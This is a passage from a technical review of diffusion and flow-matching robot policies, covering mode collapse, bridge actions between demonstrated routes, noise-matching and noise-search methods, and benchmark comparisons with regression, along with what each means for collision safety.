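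### An earlier finding in image models

Researchers had already studied samples between modes in image generation, an effect that Aithal and colleagues called mode interpolation in 2024. In addition to the experiment with one-dimensional clusters described earlier, they trained a diffusion model on simple images that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the generated images had two shapes of the same kind. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, generated some hands with extra or missing fingers. When a model was trained on a grid of 25 clusters, the invalid samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

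To find the cause, they replaced the trained network with the exact denoising direction, which they could calculate for the simple clusters, and the in-between samples disappeared. The error therefore came from the network's smooth approximation of an abrupt change, not from the sampling procedure. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, worked out mathematically how such smoothing produces samples between training points. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) also links smoothing to invalid images.

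Interpolation is not always a fault. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that some blends are valid and even useful.

Aithal and colleagues also found that, for invalid samples, the model's prediction of the finished result kept changing during the last steps of sampling. Discarding the least stable samples removed 95% of the invalid ones in the one-dimensional test and kept 98% of the valid ones. On images of hands, it removed 80% and kept 81%. This filter cannot reliably catch a policy that concentrates its probability on a single bad action.

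### Balanced data, one-sided policies

Diffusion policies can also lose modes when the training data represent them equally. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Push-T by turning the T-shaped block exactly 180 degrees from its target, so that pushing it clockwise works as well as counterclockwise. Half of every training batch was demonstrations and half was their mirror images, so each batch was balanced between the two directions.

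Ten policies trained from different random seeds each ran 50 times from the same start. On average, a policy pushed in its usual direction in 97.6% of its runs, and all 12 exceptions came from two policies. Some policies usually pushed clockwise and others counterclockwise, which suggests that chance events in training determined the direction.

This contrasts sharply with the original Push-T result of Chi and colleagues, whose diffusion policy went each way about equally often. Training time may explain part of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues' policies became more one-sided as they trained.

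As in the image study, an exact denoiser then replaced the trained networks. It was computed from the demonstrated action chunks for that starting observation, and with the same sampler it produced both directions about equally often. When it was given 256 noise vectors, its outputs were closest to 174 different demonstrated chunks, compared with an average of only 2.6 for the trained networks. The trained networks had lost one direction and most of the variety within the other.

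In their explanation, training adds a random noise vector to each demonstrated chunk, regardless of the direction the chunk pushes. The first few movements of a clockwise push and a counterclockwise push can be quite similar, so their noisy versions overlap. Where they overlap, the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average of the two.

Averaging at this stage is normal. The exact denoiser does it too, but its predictions split into two groups as the noise decreases. The network has to learn that split from finite data. If its response to small differences is too weak, nearly all samples stay together, and a slight bias left over from training can push them to the same side.

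Zhang and colleagues moved the noisy input in a straight line from the centre of one mode to the centre of the other and measured how much the predicted action changed. At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, the prediction changed by 4.29 with the exact denoiser but by only 0.24 with the trained networks.

### Matching noise to actions

The proposed remedy changes which noise vector each chunk receives in training:

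1. Train normally until the policy scores at least 60% on the task, provided that every demonstrated mode still appears in test runs.
2. For each batch of *B* chunks, draw *B* noise vectors.
3. Flatten each chunk into a list of numbers, subtract the batch mean from each number and divide by the batch standard deviation. Call the result *ã*<sub>i</sub>.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing π that minimises the total distance Σ‖*ã*<sub>i</sub> − ε<sub>π(i)</sub>‖. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, does this exactly.
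5. Add the matched noise to the original chunks and train the network to predict that noise, with the usual squared error.
6. At deployment, draw ordinary random noise and sample as before.

Suppose a batch contains the gripper positions −10 and +10, which standardise to −1 and +1, and the noise draws are 0.8 and −0.5. Pairing −1 with −0.5 and +1 with 0.8 gives a total distance of 0.7, compared with 3.3 for the opposite pairing. Over many batches, negative noise tends to go with the left route and positive noise with the right one, so the noise gives the network some information about the route from the start. In Push-T, the network's response rose from 0.24 to 1.93, a little under half that of the exact denoiser.

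The remedy made the policies less one-sided in all five two-mode tasks. In the last two tasks in this table, a real humanoid robot could use either hand.

| Task | Share of preferred mode, standard | Share of preferred mode, matched | Task score, standard | Task score, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack Blocks | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% | 97.8% |
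| Fruit-to-Plate | 100% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can-to-Bin | 100% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

The Push-T score measures how much of the target the block covers, and the other scores are success rates. Each humanoid result comes from a single trained policy, so chance could explain part of the drops in those results.

In two simulated tasks with four modes each, standard training lost one mode completely. Matching restored both lost modes, but overall success fell from 100% to 93% in Place Shoe and from 87% to 73% in Rotate QR Code, where the restored mode succeeded in only 40% of its runs. A policy may therefore choose a restored mode before it can carry it out reliably.

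The method may have another weakness, because the matching step compares noise with actions but ignores observations. If a scene allows only the left route, training will mostly pair that scene with "left" noise, but at deployment the network can receive any noise. Zhang and colleagues do not test whether this mismatch contributes to the lower success rates.

They describe the method as label-free. The matching needs no mode labels, but their rule for when to start it does, because someone has to check that every mode still appears. In Push-T, the preferred direction accounted for 65% of runs when matching started at epoch 50 and 77% when it started at epoch 100. Starting at the beginning gave a similar balance to epoch 50 but reduced the task score to 90%.

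### Collapse through memorisation

Random noise pairing cannot be the full explanation, because the diffusion policies in the navigation tasks also used it and covered nearly all the valid routes. Those policies predicted complete routes, which differ from one another much more than the opening movements of a Push-T run do, so overlap may have been less of a problem.

Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*. A recording of a robot task usually pairs each exact observation with only the action the operator took next, even if the operator could have chosen another. A large network that trains for long enough can memorise these pairs.

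One experiment used a synthetic task in which an action is valid if its first number falls in one of four intervals, whose positions depend on the observation. Every training set had 1,000 observation-action pairs. One contained 1,000 observations with a single action each, and another contained ten observations with 100 actions each. At the observations used in training, the policy trained on single actions sampled from only one mode, while the policy trained on 100 actions per observation sampled evenly from all four.

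At new observations, the first policy still collapsed to almost the same action on every draw, and that action was often invalid. For 58% of these observations, fewer than 15 of its 1,000 draws were valid. A position picked at random from the range spanned by the intervals would fall outside them 60% of the time, so the policy did little better than chance. Policies trained with ten or 100 actions per observation failed this badly at fewer than 1% of new observations.

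The problem went away with more data. With 100,000 pairs, the policy trained on one action per observation matched the others. Chia and colleagues leave open whether large robot models have enough data to avoid memorisation.

Memorisation does not easily explain the Push-T result, because at least 174 demonstrated chunks shared the starting observation. In the made-up task, 100 actions per observation were enough to keep all four modes, even with random noise pairing. The two studies probably describe different ways a policy can lose a mode.

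Where memorisation is the cause, the obvious remedy is to record several actions from the same state. Chia and colleagues did this in a simulation of a robot unloading a truck, and the policy became more varied and more successful, but collecting the data took about 30 times as much computation. Collecting such data from a human operator also requires resetting the scene exactly between attempts, which is hard outside a simulator.

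### When collapse is safer

A policy that has collapsed to one good route can't blend it with another. If the tissue-grasping robot always goes left and the left side is always safe, losing the right side does no harm. Collapse may also remove a rare unsafe mode, but only by luck.

If a new object that the policy does not recognise blocks the gripper's left route in some scenes, a policy that always goes left will hit it in all of those scenes, and one that always goes right will never hit it. A balanced sampler will hit it about half the time and may also produce bridge actions. If chance determines which route a policy collapses to, collapsed policies are on average no more dangerous here than the balanced one.

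Keeping the second mode therefore helps only if the system can detect the blockage and switch. *CS-Pi* (2026) includes a small test of such switching, using a flow policy with two equal clusters of actions, one of which the experimenters made entirely unsafe. Of 500 draws, 241 landed in the unsafe cluster, and the paper's sampling method moved 85.9% of those to the other cluster. When the policy had only one mode, one setting of a rival method returned unsafe actions.

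This makes collapse a reasonable choice for a fixed workplace where engineers have checked the remaining route and can stop the robot if something blocks it, but a poor one where obstacles move and stopping is dangerous. In either case, engineers need to know which mode the policy kept, and the Push-T results suggest checking again after every retraining.

### What small labelled tasks cannot show

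Every strategy demonstrated in the navigation, tissue-grasping and Push-T experiments was valid, so the results concern averaging, bridges and collapse. They provide little evidence about policies that imitate an occasional bad demonstration. Noise matching could make that problem worse, because it helps less common modes survive without any information about whether they are safe.

The tests also have too few samples to find very rare failures. Fifty Push-T runs can reveal a strong preference for one direction, but a harmful action with a probability of one in 10,000 would almost certainly not appear. Even in the 4,096 draws of the bridge measurement, there is about a two-in-three chance that it would not appear.

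Choices are easy to label when they are as distinct as left and right, but a robot can grasp a cloth at countless points, with no obvious boundary between one strategy and the next. The experimenters also made their modes equally common, whereas real operators may use one strategy nearly all the time. Datres and colleagues found few separate modes in the standard simulated datasets they examined, so the failure rates from their navigation tasks may not apply to those benchmarks.

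## Benchmark comparisons of sampling and regression

Experimenters designed the navigation and tissue-grasping tasks so that averaging two strategies would fail. Most robot-learning benchmarks were not designed this way, and regression does much better on them. Pan and colleagues compared regression with flow matching on 28 common benchmarks, with tasks ranging from lifting an object to hanging up a tool. Depending on the benchmark, the policies received exact positions, camera images, 3D point clouds, or images with a language instruction.

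Earlier comparisons often gave the generative policy a newer network, so it was unclear whether the sampling or the network had helped. Pan and colleagues trained generative and regression policies on the same networks. They turned a flow network into a regression policy by fixing its noise and flow-time inputs at zero and training it to output the demonstrated action. They used three architectures with about 20 million parameters each, and for LIBERO they fine-tuned π0 as both kinds of policy.

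Flow matching was more than 5% ahead on only a few tasks, all of which needed high precision. The table shows scores for policies that received exact positions, with the best architecture and checkpoint for each method.

| Task | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100% | 100% |
| Square, demonstrators of mixed skill | 94% | 90% |
| Kitchen | 98% | 100% |
| Push-T | 95% | 98% |
| Tool-Hang | 68% | 86% |
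| Transport, skilled demonstrators | 68% | 88% |
| Transport, demonstrators of mixed skill | 28% | 52% |

The choice of network affected scores at least as much as the choice of method. Regression's score on Tool-Hang ranged from 40% to 68% across the three architectures. With camera images and one of the transformers, regression scored 94% on Transport and flow matching scored 80%. Using absolute error as the training loss raised regression's Tool-Hang score from 50% to 76% with one network, but lowered its score on LIBERO's long tasks from 78% to 62%.

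### Three tests for separate modes

Push-T and Kitchen are both considered multimodal benchmarks. In Kitchen, for example, a robot can do the chores in any order. Regression nearly matched flow matching on both, so Pan and colleagues ran three tests of whether multimodality explained flow matching's success.

The first test sampled many actions from different noise vectors at moments when a choice between actions seemed most likely, such as the start of a Kitchen run or a Push-T position on the block's axis of symmetry. The actions formed a single cluster each time, and in Push-T they all went to the same side.

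The second test replaced random noise with zero noise, or with the mean of 64 sampled actions:

| Task | Zero noise | Random noise | Mean of 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang | 78% | 80% | 76% |

The mean action scored only two to four points lower. It should have failed badly, as it does in the gripper example, if these policies often had to choose between distant modes. However, the mean action can be safe even when the policy has a rare unsafe mode. If 99% of draws put the gripper at −10 cm and 1% put it at +3 cm, the mean is −9.87 cm and the gripper passes safely, although one draw in 100 would hit the obstacle. There is also a 53% chance that none of the 64 draws is unsafe.

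For the third test, Pan and colleagues removed multimodality from the data. They recorded new demonstrations with a deterministic flow policy, with its noise fixed at zero, and discarded its failed runs. Flow matching succeeded 78% of the time with the original human data and regression 58%. With the new data, they succeeded 72% and 64% of the time. Flow matching still led, so multimodality cannot explain its whole advantage. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so multimodality could still explain much of it. The new demonstrations may also have been easier to imitate for other reasons, such as smoother motion.

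Pan and colleagues attribute the missing modes to sparse data. Observations have many dimensions and demonstrations are few, so the data rarely contain two different actions for nearly the same observation. A policy can then go left in one scene and right in a slightly different one without any randomness. In 1,000 Kitchen runs per method, regression completed the chores in about as wide a variety of orders as flow matching.

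A regression policy of this kind can still produce bridge actions. If its action changes continuously from left to right as the scene changes, then for some scene in between, the policy moves the gripper into the obstacle. The collision depends on the scene instead of the noise, so it happens every time that scene occurs.

Flow matching does not appear to switch between routes more sharply than regression as the scene changes. In Pan and colleagues' measurements on Push-T, Kitchen and Tool-Hang, regression was more sensitive to changes in the observation. They also proved a limit on flow matching's sensitivity for the case where the actions for each observation form a single concentrated cluster (formally, a κ-log-concave distribution). If the ideal velocity changes by at most *L* per unit change in the observation, the action changes by at most *L*√(1 + 1/κ), even with infinitely many integration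 steps.

### Counting modes in the demonstrations

A single cluster in a trained policy does not prove that the demonstrations had only one mode. In the balanced Push-T experiment of Zhang and colleagues, two-sided data produced one-sided policies. Datres and colleagues examined the demonstrations directly, with an estimator that works as follows:

1. Pick a recorded robot state and find the most similar state in each of the other demonstrations of the same task. Keep the matches that differ by no more than about half a standard deviation per coordinate.
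2. Take the next 10 or 30 actions after each match and compress each chunk to two numbers.
3. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the states and compressed chunks together, and use it to estimate the distribution of chunks at the exact state picked. This helps to avoid counting an extra mode just because the matched states differ slightly.
4. Draw 4,096 samples from that distribution and move each one uphill to a peak in the density. Samples that reach the same peak belong to the same mode.
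5. Drop modes with less than 2.5% of the samples and count the rest.

The estimator gave 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92 on the four navigation tasks, where the true numbers are 2, 4, 16 and 16. The next table gives its averages over 1,000 sampled states per robot dataset, alongside policies' scores at the end of training.

| Dataset | Modes, 10 actions | Modes, 30 actions | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
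| Push-T | 1.068 | 1.005 | 0.72 of 1 | 0.83 of 1 |
| Kitchen | 1.143 | 1.231 | 2.76 of 4 | 2.53 of 4 |
| BlockPush | 1.136 | 1.164 | 1.99 of 2 | 0.47 of 2 |
| LIBERO | 1.014 | 1.027 | 94% | 92% |
| Meta-World | 1.037 | 1.067 | 58% | 34% |
| Tissue grasping | 1.468 | 2.267 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The simulated datasets average little more than one mode per state, and among them the mode count does not predict which method performs better. Flow matching led on Push-T, where the estimator found almost no ambiguity, but lost badly on BlockPush. Its BlockPush score had been 1.61 earlier in training, so much of the gap came from a late collapse in performance.

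The average number of modes per state can be close to one even if a few states involve important choices. Push-T's average of 1.005 means that one state in 200 has two modes, if no state has more than two. Datres and colleagues note that ambiguity may be concentrated at the start of a task or where routes divide, and every run may pass through such a state. The estimate also depends on how similar states must be to count as matches. With a stricter limit of 0.3 standard deviations, Kitchen's average falls from 1.231 to exactly 1, possibly because fewer demonstrations qualify as matches.

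The 2.5% cutoff matters most for safety because it would remove the 1% of gripper demonstrations that clip the obstacle. A count of one mode therefore does not rule out a rare unsafe mode.

### Why flow matching wins on precise tasks

To explain why flow matching does better on tasks such as Tool-Hang, Pan and colleagues separated three of its components: learning a distribution of actions, adding noise during training, and computing each action in several passes, with a training target for every pass. They then built a "minimal iterative policy", which keeps the training noise and multiple passes but does not learn a distribution.

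This policy uses one network *f*, which receives the observation *o*, a partly formed action and a flow time. For a demonstrated action *a* and Gaussian noise *z*, training minimises the average of

‖*f*(*o*, 0, 0) − *a*‖² + ‖*f*(*o*, 0.9*a* + 0.1*z*, 0.9) − *a*‖²

The policy uses no noise at deployment. The first pass computes *a*₀ = *f*(*o*, 0, 0), and the second computes the final action, *f*(*o*, 0.9*a*₀, 0.9). Training with noise prepares the second pass for slightly wrong first guesses.

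On Tool-Hang, the two-pass policy succeeded 80% of the time. Its success rate fell to 54% without the training noise, and a one-pass policy with noise also reached 54%. On LIBERO's long tasks, the two-pass policy scored 82.2%, compared with 81.6% for flow matching. It was unreliable on the Square task with camera images and one transformer, where its best checkpoint reached 90% but its last five checkpoints averaged 4%.

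Prediction error on held-out demonstrations did not explain these differences. With one architecture, regression had a lower error than flow matching (0.063 against 0.080) but succeeded on Tool-Hang only 20% of the time, against 76%. Pan and colleagues therefore looked at states slightly off the demonstrated path, where a robot ends up after a small mistake. They collected the expert actions from the most similar training states as the columns of a matrix *A* and measured how far the policy's action *a* was from the nearest weighted combination of them:

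min<sub>*c*</sub> ‖*a* − *Ac*‖

Flow matching and the two-pass policy stayed closer to the expert actions than regression did, a property that Pan and colleagues call manifold adherence. They suggest that precise tasks tolerate errors in some directions much better than in others, and that manifold adherence reduces the errors those tasks tolerate least. They do not know why repeated passes produce this adherence.

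Manifold adherence does not measure safety. If one nearby expert passed 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and another passed 10 cm to the right, the average of their actions leads straight into the obstacle. Its distance under this metric is still zero, because the average is a weighted combination of the two expert actions.

The two-pass policy can also fail when demonstrations conflict. In the gripper example, with 10 cm as one unit, an ideal first pass gives the mean, −2.07 cm, so the second pass receives −1.86 cm. The ideal second pass then averages the demonstrated actions, weighting each by how likely it is to have produced that input. The noise has a standard deviation of only 1 cm, so nearly all the weight goes to the closest action, the unsafe one at +3 cm. The gripper would hit the obstacle on every run, although only 1% of demonstrators did. Without the unsafe demonstrations, the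 second pass would output −10 cm and the gripper would pass safely. A real network gets almost no training inputs near −1.86 cm, so its output there is hard to predict.

### Using noise mainly at decision points

The MARS policy of Jia and colleagues adjusts its randomness to the situation, so that it can use more at a junction than in a narrow gate. It is a flow policy that starts from a mixture of Gaussian noise and the robot's recent actions:

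starting point = (1 − *w*) × recent actions + *w* × noise

A small network sets *w* between 0 and 1 for each action dimension. The noise never disappears completely, but *w* can be small where there is only one good action. The number of integration steps also scales with the largest *w*, up to ten.

Without an extra loss term, training would push *w* towards zero, because recent actions are usually a better starting point than noise. For each training example, this term measures how much the next actions differ among 20 other examples with similar recent actions. If the starting points vary less than those next actions, the term pushes *w* up.

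Jia and colleagues tested MARS on eight simulated and four real tasks. On the real robots, they report a 16.67% improvement in average success over flow matching, but they ran only 10 or 20 trials per policy on each task. MARS used the two demonstrated strategies about as evenly as flow matching did, and it produced an action in about 5 milliseconds, compared with 28 for flow matching. In simulated navigation, a deterministic policy that started from recent actions alone often got stuck near an obstacle.

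MARS also did well on tasks with only one strategy to learn. After 100 epochs of training to stack cubes in one simulator, it succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 86% for the deterministic policy and 58% for flow matching. Jia and colleagues think a little noise helps the policy absorb small differences between demonstrations.

Reducing the noise in a narrow gate should make stray actions there less likely, but bridge actions remain possible at junctions, where *w* is high. The extra loss term also cannot distinguish valid alternatives from mistakes, so a few demonstrations that clip an obstacle increase the measured variety and can add noise there.

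### Regression as a training aid for driving

Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, combined regression and sampling in a different way. Their network processes an image and passes the result to both a diffusion policy and a regression branch. Training minimises

α × regression loss + (1 − α) × diffusion loss

The regression branch helps the network learn useful image features. Machado and Antonelo remove it after training, so the final policy still samples its actions.

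The first test was a toy task in which the policy picks a point in a picture and any point inside a shape is valid. Regression missed the nearest shape by 4.02 on average, plain diffusion by 0.68 and the hybrid by 0.61. The next test used CARLA, a driving simulator, where the policies received a simplified map from above. When the map showed the planned route, regression lasted for 83% of the time limit on average before an infraction ended the run. Plain diffusion and the hybrid each completed all 30 runs at their selected checkpoints. Thirty clean runs leave considerable uncertainty, since a policy with a 9.5% risk of an infraction per run would still complete all 30 about 5% of the time.

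In a harder test, the map did not show the route, so the car had to choose which way to go at each junction. The table gives the highest average distances among the checkpoints tested, in simulator units.

| Policy | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 125 | 71 |
| Diffusion | 52 | 166 |
| Diffusion-2BC | 305 | 384 |

Plain diffusion did worse than regression in the training town and better in the new one, so sampling alone gave no consistent advantage. Regression drove the same path on every run, while the distances for both diffusion policies varied widely between draws. The hybrid clearly did best in both towns, but each result comes from only one or two trained models per method.

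Distance is a poor guide to safety in this test because Machado and Antonelo switched off the checks for red lights and stop signs and relaxed the rule against driving in the wrong lane. A car could run a red light and keep adding to its score. Each diffusion action also took about 0.32 seconds to compute, compared with 0.05 for regression. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4.4 metres in 0.32 seconds and 0.7 metres in 0.05.

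### Equal success is not equal safety

The manipulation benchmarks are similarly limited because their scores don't measure harm. Pan and colleagues score Tool-Hang and Kitchen by task completion and Push-T by the block's final coverage of the target.

Two policies can have the same success rate and very different safety records. Suppose each completes 95 of 100 runs, but one stops in all five of its failures while the other crushes an object in three of its five.

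Regression and sampling perform almost equally well on the benchmarks, so regression can often complete the same tasks. These results do not establish whether either method causes less harm than the other.

### Is sampling an avoidable risk?

The benchmarks give good reason to avoid random sampling on similar tasks. Zero noise worked about as well as random noise in all three of Pan and colleagues' tasks, and their two-pass policy performed as well as flow matching on most of the precise tasks with no randomness at deployment. If sampling brings no benefit, even a small chance of drawing a harmful action is a needless risk. Regression can also dilute a rare mistake in the data that a faithful sampler would reproduce, as in the example where the mean stayed at −9.87 cm. A deterministic policy's failures are also easier to reproduce and fix.

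But theory predicts near parity when almost every state has only one good action, so these results reveal little about junctions, where several actions are good but their average may be dangerous. In the tissue-grasping trials, regression headed for the forbidden region every time. Larger datasets could make this problem more common. If modes are missing because demonstrations are sparse, adding demonstrators will produce more cases in which people acted differently in nearly the same situation. Pan and colleagues leave open the question of multimodality in multi-task training, and Datres and colleagues do the same for large datasets from real robots.

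Setting the noise to zero can still cause collisions at junctions. In the simplified gripper task, half the demonstrators go left and half go right, and zero noise lies midway between the noise values that lead left and those that lead right. With zero noise, an ideal flow policy therefore stays at 0 cm and hits the obstacle every time, while ten-step random sampling hits it in 0.008% of draws.

The benchmarks therefore support removing randomness only where engineers have established that there is one good action. An average over a whole dataset is not enough to establish this. Engineers need to look for separate modes at the junctions and check whether the mean or zero-noise action is safe there.

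## Repeated draws from the same situation

In an ordinary benchmark, both the scene and the initial noise change from run to run, so experimenters cannot tell from the score which one caused a failure. To isolate the effect of the noise, they repeat the run from the same starting state with new noise and compare the results. Physical scenes are hard to reset exactly, so on a real robot some of the variation comes from small differences in the starting state.

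In *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a flow-matching VLA repeatedly from the same reset scene and got both successes and failures. Small differences in the first action chunk compounded over each run. Yao and colleagues conclude that a run may fail because of an unlucky draw rather than because the policy cannot do the task.

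They also tested a real two-armed robot that had to grasp a bowl. In 100 runs, the original policy succeeded 32 times, missed the bowl 27 times and made "invalid contact" 41 times, meaning the gripper reached the rim in a bad pose. After 150 updates based on the robot's own successes and failures, the policy succeeded 54 times. Misses fell to 12, but invalid contacts fell only to 34. Yao and colleagues consider an invalid contact closer to success than a miss, but it may be less safe, because a badly placed gripper can knock over or crush the bowl.

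Most of the studies below record only whether the task succeeded. They can show that a change in the noise caused a failure, but not how often such failures do harm.

Some of the variation between draws is network error. *UniVEP* (2026) compared networks that predict the velocity with networks that predict the finished action directly, on 2,004 observations with eight noise vectors each. After a single evaluation from pure noise, the velocity networks' estimates of the action varied more. The best estimate at that point is the mean action, as in one-step sampling. A velocity network must cancel the noise exactly to produce this mean, while a direct network only has to ignore the noise. The test covers the first estimate, not the action after all the integration steps, so it does not establish which design is safer.

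### Searching for a good noise vector

If some noise vectors lead to success and others to failure, an engineer can look for a good one and keep using it. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, call a fixed vector that outperforms fresh noise a golden ticket. Their simplest search works as follows:

1. Draw a set of random noise vectors.
2. Run the policy with each vector from several starting states, using the same vector for every prediction.
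3. Keep the vector with the best average score.
4. Compare it with ordinary sampling on new starting states.

Another version, the cross-entropy method, repeats the search in rounds. After each round, it draws new vectors from a Gaussian fitted to the best ones so far. Neither version changes the policy's weights.

The best vector outperformed fresh noise on 46 of 51 tasks and matched it on three more. In one simulated task, success rose from 42.8% to 95.0%. On a real robot that picked up blocks, a search tested six vectors for 25 runs each, and the best one raised success from 80% to 98% in 50 new runs. With another vector from the same search, the robot succeeded in only two of 50 runs. Anyone able to set the noise could therefore make this policy fail almost every time without changing its weights.

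Patil and colleagues tested a policy on a task where a robot had to get past three rows of obstacles to reach a finish line. The demonstrations covered two routes. Of the 300 fixed noise vectors they tried, a few led to a route that no demonstrator had taken, though a new route isn't necessarily dangerous. The policy also produced unwanted routes with ordinary sampling, so fixing the noise did not cause them.

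### What fixing the noise makes safe

A fixed vector makes failures easier to reproduce, but its effect on the success rate depends heavily on the task. This table shows success rates for SmolVLA, a small VLA, on four of the ten tasks in one LIBERO suite, and the average over all ten.

| Noise | Task 0 | Task 2 | Task 5 | Task 9 | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh for each prediction | 72% | 86% | 78% | 68% | 81.6% |
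| Fixed, best on average | 84% | 92% | 64% | 18% | 79.0% |
| Fixed, best on task 0 | 100% | 0% | 56% | 0% | 34.0% |
| Fixed, best on task 9 | 0% | 88% | 4% | 90% | 40.6% |

In all three suites tested this way, even the fixed vector with the best average did worse than fresh noise. Repeated searches can also give different results. In a task where the robot puts a carrot on a plate, three searches found vectors that succeeded in 78.7%, 51.3% and 93.0% of new runs, compared with 72% for fresh noise.

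With its noise fixed, the policy can still hit the obstacle, as a regression policy can, in scenes between those where it goes left and those where it goes right. The search can miss these scenes because it tests only some of the ones the robot will meet.

The search improves only what the engineer chooses to score, so a vector chosen for success alone may make the robot no gentler than other vectors would. Patil and colleagues scored 400 vectors on both success and speed, and found that some made the robot faster but also more likely to fail. An engineer could score the same runs on contact force or distance from people if the robot recorded them.

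### How noise pushes the arm in one direction

Some of the difference between good and bad noise vectors may come from their temporal mean, which Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) examined in *ε̃*. This is the average over all the steps in a chunk, calculated separately for each action coordinate. The average of 50 standard Gaussian numbers typically differs from zero by about 0.14. A negative average for the vertical coordinate may push the whole chunk downwards.

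To test this, they combined 64 noise vectors with 120 pairs of observations and instructions. For each vector, they measured how far the resulting actions deviated from the average over all vectors, and compared the direction of this deviation with the temporal mean. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means identical directions, was 0.98 for π0, 0.96 for its successor π0.5 and 0.87 for GR00T N1.7, another VLA. Reversing the sign of the noise tended to reverse the deviation.

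Lee and colleagues explain this with a model in which the actions for each observation form a single Gaussian cluster. Let μ be the mean chunk and Σ the covariance between its time steps. An ideal flow policy then turns noise ε into

*A* = μ + Σ<sup>1/2</sup>ε

For a chunk of *H* steps, the expected average deviation is the temporal mean multiplied by (1/*H*)**1**ᵀΣ<sup>1/2</sup>**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. This factor is always positive, so this expected deviation points the same way as the temporal mean.

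Suppose demonstrators differ only by a constant offset with standard deviation σ, so that one person always moves slightly lower than another. The factor is then σ√*H*, or about 7σ for 50 steps, so a temporal mean of −0.14 lowers the whole chunk by about σ. The model has only one mode, so it covers variation within a route but not the choice between routes.

The first remedy subtracts the temporal mean from the noise before sampling. The second adds a training penalty when a noise vector and its opposite lead to different estimates of the same demonstrated action. On a real arm running π0.5, together they raised success from 40% to 68% over ten tasks with five trials each. Without them, the arm often pressed down into objects and stopped. This did not happen in the 50 trials with both remedies, but that result is still consistent with a risk of up to about 6% per trial.

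Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the training penalty may reduce useful variety. In the gripper example, it could pull the "left" and "right" estimates towards each other, and so towards the obstacle between them.

### Freezing the noise between predictions

In *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the first random vector of each run for every later prediction, without searching for a better one. They tested this with π0 on LIBERO's long tasks, varying both the number of integration steps and the number of actions the robot executed before the next prediction.

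| Integration steps | Actions executed per prediction | Success, fresh noise | Success, frozen noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 81.2% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 5 | 78.5% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 20 | 86.9% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 90.5% | 89.3% |

With ten steps and frequent predictions, freezing the noise nearly halved the success rate. π0.5 showed the same pattern. When it executed two actions per prediction, freezing the noise lowered its success rate from 88.5% to 48.9% with ten steps, but only from 88.1% to 76.8% with two steps.

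Two integration steps lose less than ten because they produce less varied actions. For a single Gaussian cluster, Yang and colleagues derive how much of the initial noise remains after each step. With a cluster width of 0.587, which they fitted to π0, the first of two steps multiplies any deviation from the mean by 0.5 and the second by about 0.513. This reduces noise with a standard deviation of 1 to 0.256, less than half the correct width. Ten steps give about 0.51, so the predicted spread with two steps is about half the spread with ten. In the real model, the measured ratio was 0.51, and the average action barely changed.

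Yang and colleagues think fresh noise helps the ten-step policy find corrective movements. Lee and colleagues' findings suggest another possible cause. A frozen vector pushes the arm in roughly the same direction after every prediction, whereas the pushes from fresh vectors tend to cancel out. Two-step sampling would weaken the push by about half. How much an arbitrary fixed vector hurts performance also varies between tasks. Patil and colleagues tried 200 random vectors on each of two tasks. Only 2.5% beat fresh noise on one task, but more than half did on the other.

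Using statistical tests, Yang and colleagues found no clear evidence of a second mode in at least 85% of observations, so most of the spread they measured seems to lie within one mode. Their success rates therefore do not show that two-step sampling is safe where routes divide. In the simplified gripper task, even an ideal two-step sampler hits the obstacle in 33% of draws.

### Refining each draw

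Engineers can also try to correct a sample before the robot executes it. Duan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Refining VLA Sampling*, adapted a method from video generation that repeatedly predicts the finished action and adds some noise back. At noise level *s*, where 1 is pure noise and 0 is a finished action, each round consists of two operations:

predict: *Â* = *A*<sub>s</sub> − *s* × *v*

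perturb: *A*<sub>s</sub> = (1 − *s*)*Â* + *s* × fresh noise

Here *v* is the network's velocity, defined to point from the action towards the noise. The best-performing version combines two chunks:

1. Generate an ordinary chunk and a refined chunk from the same initial noise. The refined one goes through five rounds at high noise levels.
2. Average their movements. If they disagree on whether to open or close the gripper, use the ordinary chunk's command.
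3. Mix 70% of the average with 30% of fresh noise.
4. Run three rounds at *s* = 0.3, then finish sampling as usual.

The last two steps matter because an average can fall between modes. If the two chunks in the simplified gripper task go to opposite sides, their average is 0 cm. An ideal network's first prediction at *s* = 0.3 would lie outside the obstacle in about 86% of cases, and further rounds would usually bring it close to one of the routes. A real network may be less precise. Refinement also pulls samples towards common actions, whether or not those actions are safe.

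In 400 LIBERO runs with SmolVLA, this method succeeded 285 times, compared with 264 for the best ordinary setting, a gain of 5.25 percentage points. Averaging without the last two steps gave 274 successes. In the suite of long tasks, the method succeeded in 20 runs that had failed with ordinary sampling at the same execution length, but failed in ten that had succeeded.

Duan and colleagues also used refinement to measure uncertainty. They recorded how much the predicted action changed between rounds and averaged this over the whole run. The measure separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.851, meaning that a randomly chosen failed run has an 85.1% chance of having higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen successful one.

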